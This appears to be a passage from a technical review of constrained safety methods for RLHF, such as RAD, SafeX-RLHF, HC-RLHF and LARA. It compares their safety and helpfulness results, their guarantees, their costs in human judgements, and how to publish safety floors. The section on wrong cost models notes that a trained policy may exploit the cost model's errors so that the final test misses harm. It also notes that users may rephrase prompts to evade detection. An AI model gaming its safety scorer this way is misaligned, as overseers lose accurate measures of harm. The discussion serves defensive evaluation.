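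The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B and three random seeds. The cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe. RAD reached 97% when it weighted only the worst 10%, but 92% with equal weights and 88% when it focused on a single percentile. The paper describes RAD as consistently safer, but these last two versions produced a smaller share of safe responses than Safe RLHF. The version that weighted the worst 10% had a lower tail cost than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, and its responses won fewer of the reward model's comparisons. Several versions with milder weightings were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

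On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, a version that gave steadily more weight to higher costs won 30% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 21%. The version limited to the worst 10% won 29% and lost 25%, a difference within the variation between seeds. GPT-4o-mini judged which response was less harmful, so these results don't establish that either response was safe.

RAD's guarantee is also relative to a reference model, whose responses were safe only 55% of the time, so a policy could improve on it everywhere and still be unacceptable. But like Latham and Moharrami's floor, the guarantee doesn't depend on where zero falls on the cost model's scale.

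### Safety throughout training

HC-RLHF tests the model when training ends. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, require every policy that runs during training to meet the safety limits, including the experimental variants used to collect feedback. They call this requirement SafeX-RLHF. Their method maximises

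H(π) + η log(S(π) − s_min)

The logarithm falls without limit as harmlessness approaches the floor, which keeps the policy above it. Suppose the developer can mix A and C and sets a floor of 6. The best mixture has a harmlessness of 6 + η and a helpfulness of 6 − η. At η = 0.5, the policy stays half a point above the floor and gives up half a point of helpfulness.

The method uses human judgments directly, without training a reward model. Judges assess whether responses meet the safety limit, and the method uses a cautious lower estimate of the remaining margin. To decide how to change the policy, it tries small random variations and asks judges to compare the results. It then limits each update so that no safety margin shrinks by more than half.

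The guarantee holds with high probability under several assumptions. Training must start from a policy known to be safe, and near the boundary there must always be a direction that improves every safety score close to its limit. The guaranteed margin shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints. The number of human judgements grows at a rate of

1/ε⁸ + d⁵/ε⁷

where ε is the target error in helpfulness and d is the number of trained parameters. Halving ε multiplies the first term by 256, and doubling d multiplies the second by 32.

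The language-model test therefore used simulated judges and trained only eight parameters, which were added to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Each of the 300 updates used 1,024 responses for the safety estimate and 512 pairs for the comparisons, with 256 judges for each question. With one safety constraint, a run used about 157 million judgements, far more than a developer could collect from people.

No policy broke the safety limit in any of the three runs, and helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74. A multiplier method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies broke the limit during training. The rest averaged 2.86, so a developer who cares only about the released model could do better by choosing one of those. Chen and colleagues argue that people may evaluate or deploy policies before training ends. That matters most if a system keeps learning from real users. The safety limit applies to an average,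 so a policy that meets it can still give some harmful responses.

### When the cost model or the prompts are wrong

These guarantees apply to the developer's safety scores, which may be wrong. In HC-RLHF, the same cost model guides training and scores the final test, so if the policy learns to exploit the cost model's errors, the test won't detect this. The cost model also learned from rankings alone, so an average cost below 0 doesn't mean that people would judge the responses safe.

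Suppose a cost model misses 20% of harmful responses. A test that bounds the rate of flagged responses below 0.1% would bound the true harm rate below 0.125%. But training favours harmful responses that the cost model fails to flag. If training raises the miss rate to 90%, the same test only bounds the true harm rate below 1%. A cost model that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses would also raise about 30 false alarms in a test of 3,000 responses, so people would have to check the flagged responses. They should also check some unflagged responses to estimate how much harm the model misses.

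Peng and colleagues' results suggest how large the errors can be. Their cost model rated 96% of responses from Alpaca-7B trained with RePO safe, while GPT-4 rated 72% safe. For Safe RLHF, the figures were 91% and 51%. The two evaluations used partly different prompts, so the gaps could reflect disagreement between the judges, harder prompts or both.

The prompts can also change after release. The HC-RLHF theorem assumes that they don't, though the paper notes that users may rephrase requests to evade detection. For example, a model might give harmful responses to 0.05% of ordinary prompts and 5% of adversarial ones. If 1% of the test prompts are adversarial, its overall rate of harmful responses is just under 0.1%. If that share rises to 10% after release, the overall rate rises to about 0.55%. Reporting the two rates separately would reveal this risk before release.

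LARA has the same weakness, because it sets its multiplier using a small set of prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the result may be sensitive to a mismatch between these prompts and real use, and suggest resampling the prompts as a rough protection. Resampling can show how much the multiplier depends on which prompts are in the set, but it can't add kinds of prompts that are missing.

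Finally, "No Solution Found" can mean either that the limit is impossible to meet or that the test set is too small. If the measured average is below the limit and only the confidence bound exceeds it, more test data may help. If the average is well above the limit, the developer needs a better model or a different limit. A very strict floor may be achievable only by refusing almost everything, so a developer should report helpfulness alongside it.

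### When to state a floor

A safety floor is most useful when outsiders can check it. For example, another group could try to reproduce the finding that none of 3,000 responses drawn at random from last month's traffic were unsafe. Outsiders could also see if a developer raised the permitted harm rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, but a developer can relax the floor less visibly by using easier prompts, a more lenient judge or a narrower definition of harm. A developer that publishes a floor should therefore also publish the prompts, the judge, the definition of harm and the number of responses tested.

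*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* recommends hard constraints where priorities such as safety, legality or privacy are firm. Where people with a legitimate stake disagree, a single number would only hide the disagreement, so the paper recommends preserving several positions, adapting to the setting or involving those affected in the decision.

Weights make more sense when no threshold is defensible. It would be hard to justify a minimum number of warnings in medical advice, or a maximum bluntness, and a response just below such a threshold would hardly differ from one just above it. With weights, small differences change the reward only slightly, and improvement is rewarded at every level. Weights can also avoid giving up a lot of helpfulness for a tiny gain in safety, as an arbitrary minimum might require.

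A developer can set a fixed limit for some harms and use a reward penalty for others. For example, it could set a maximum rate at which the model gives detailed help with a weapon and test that the model stays within it, while penalizing a needlessly harsh tone in the reward.
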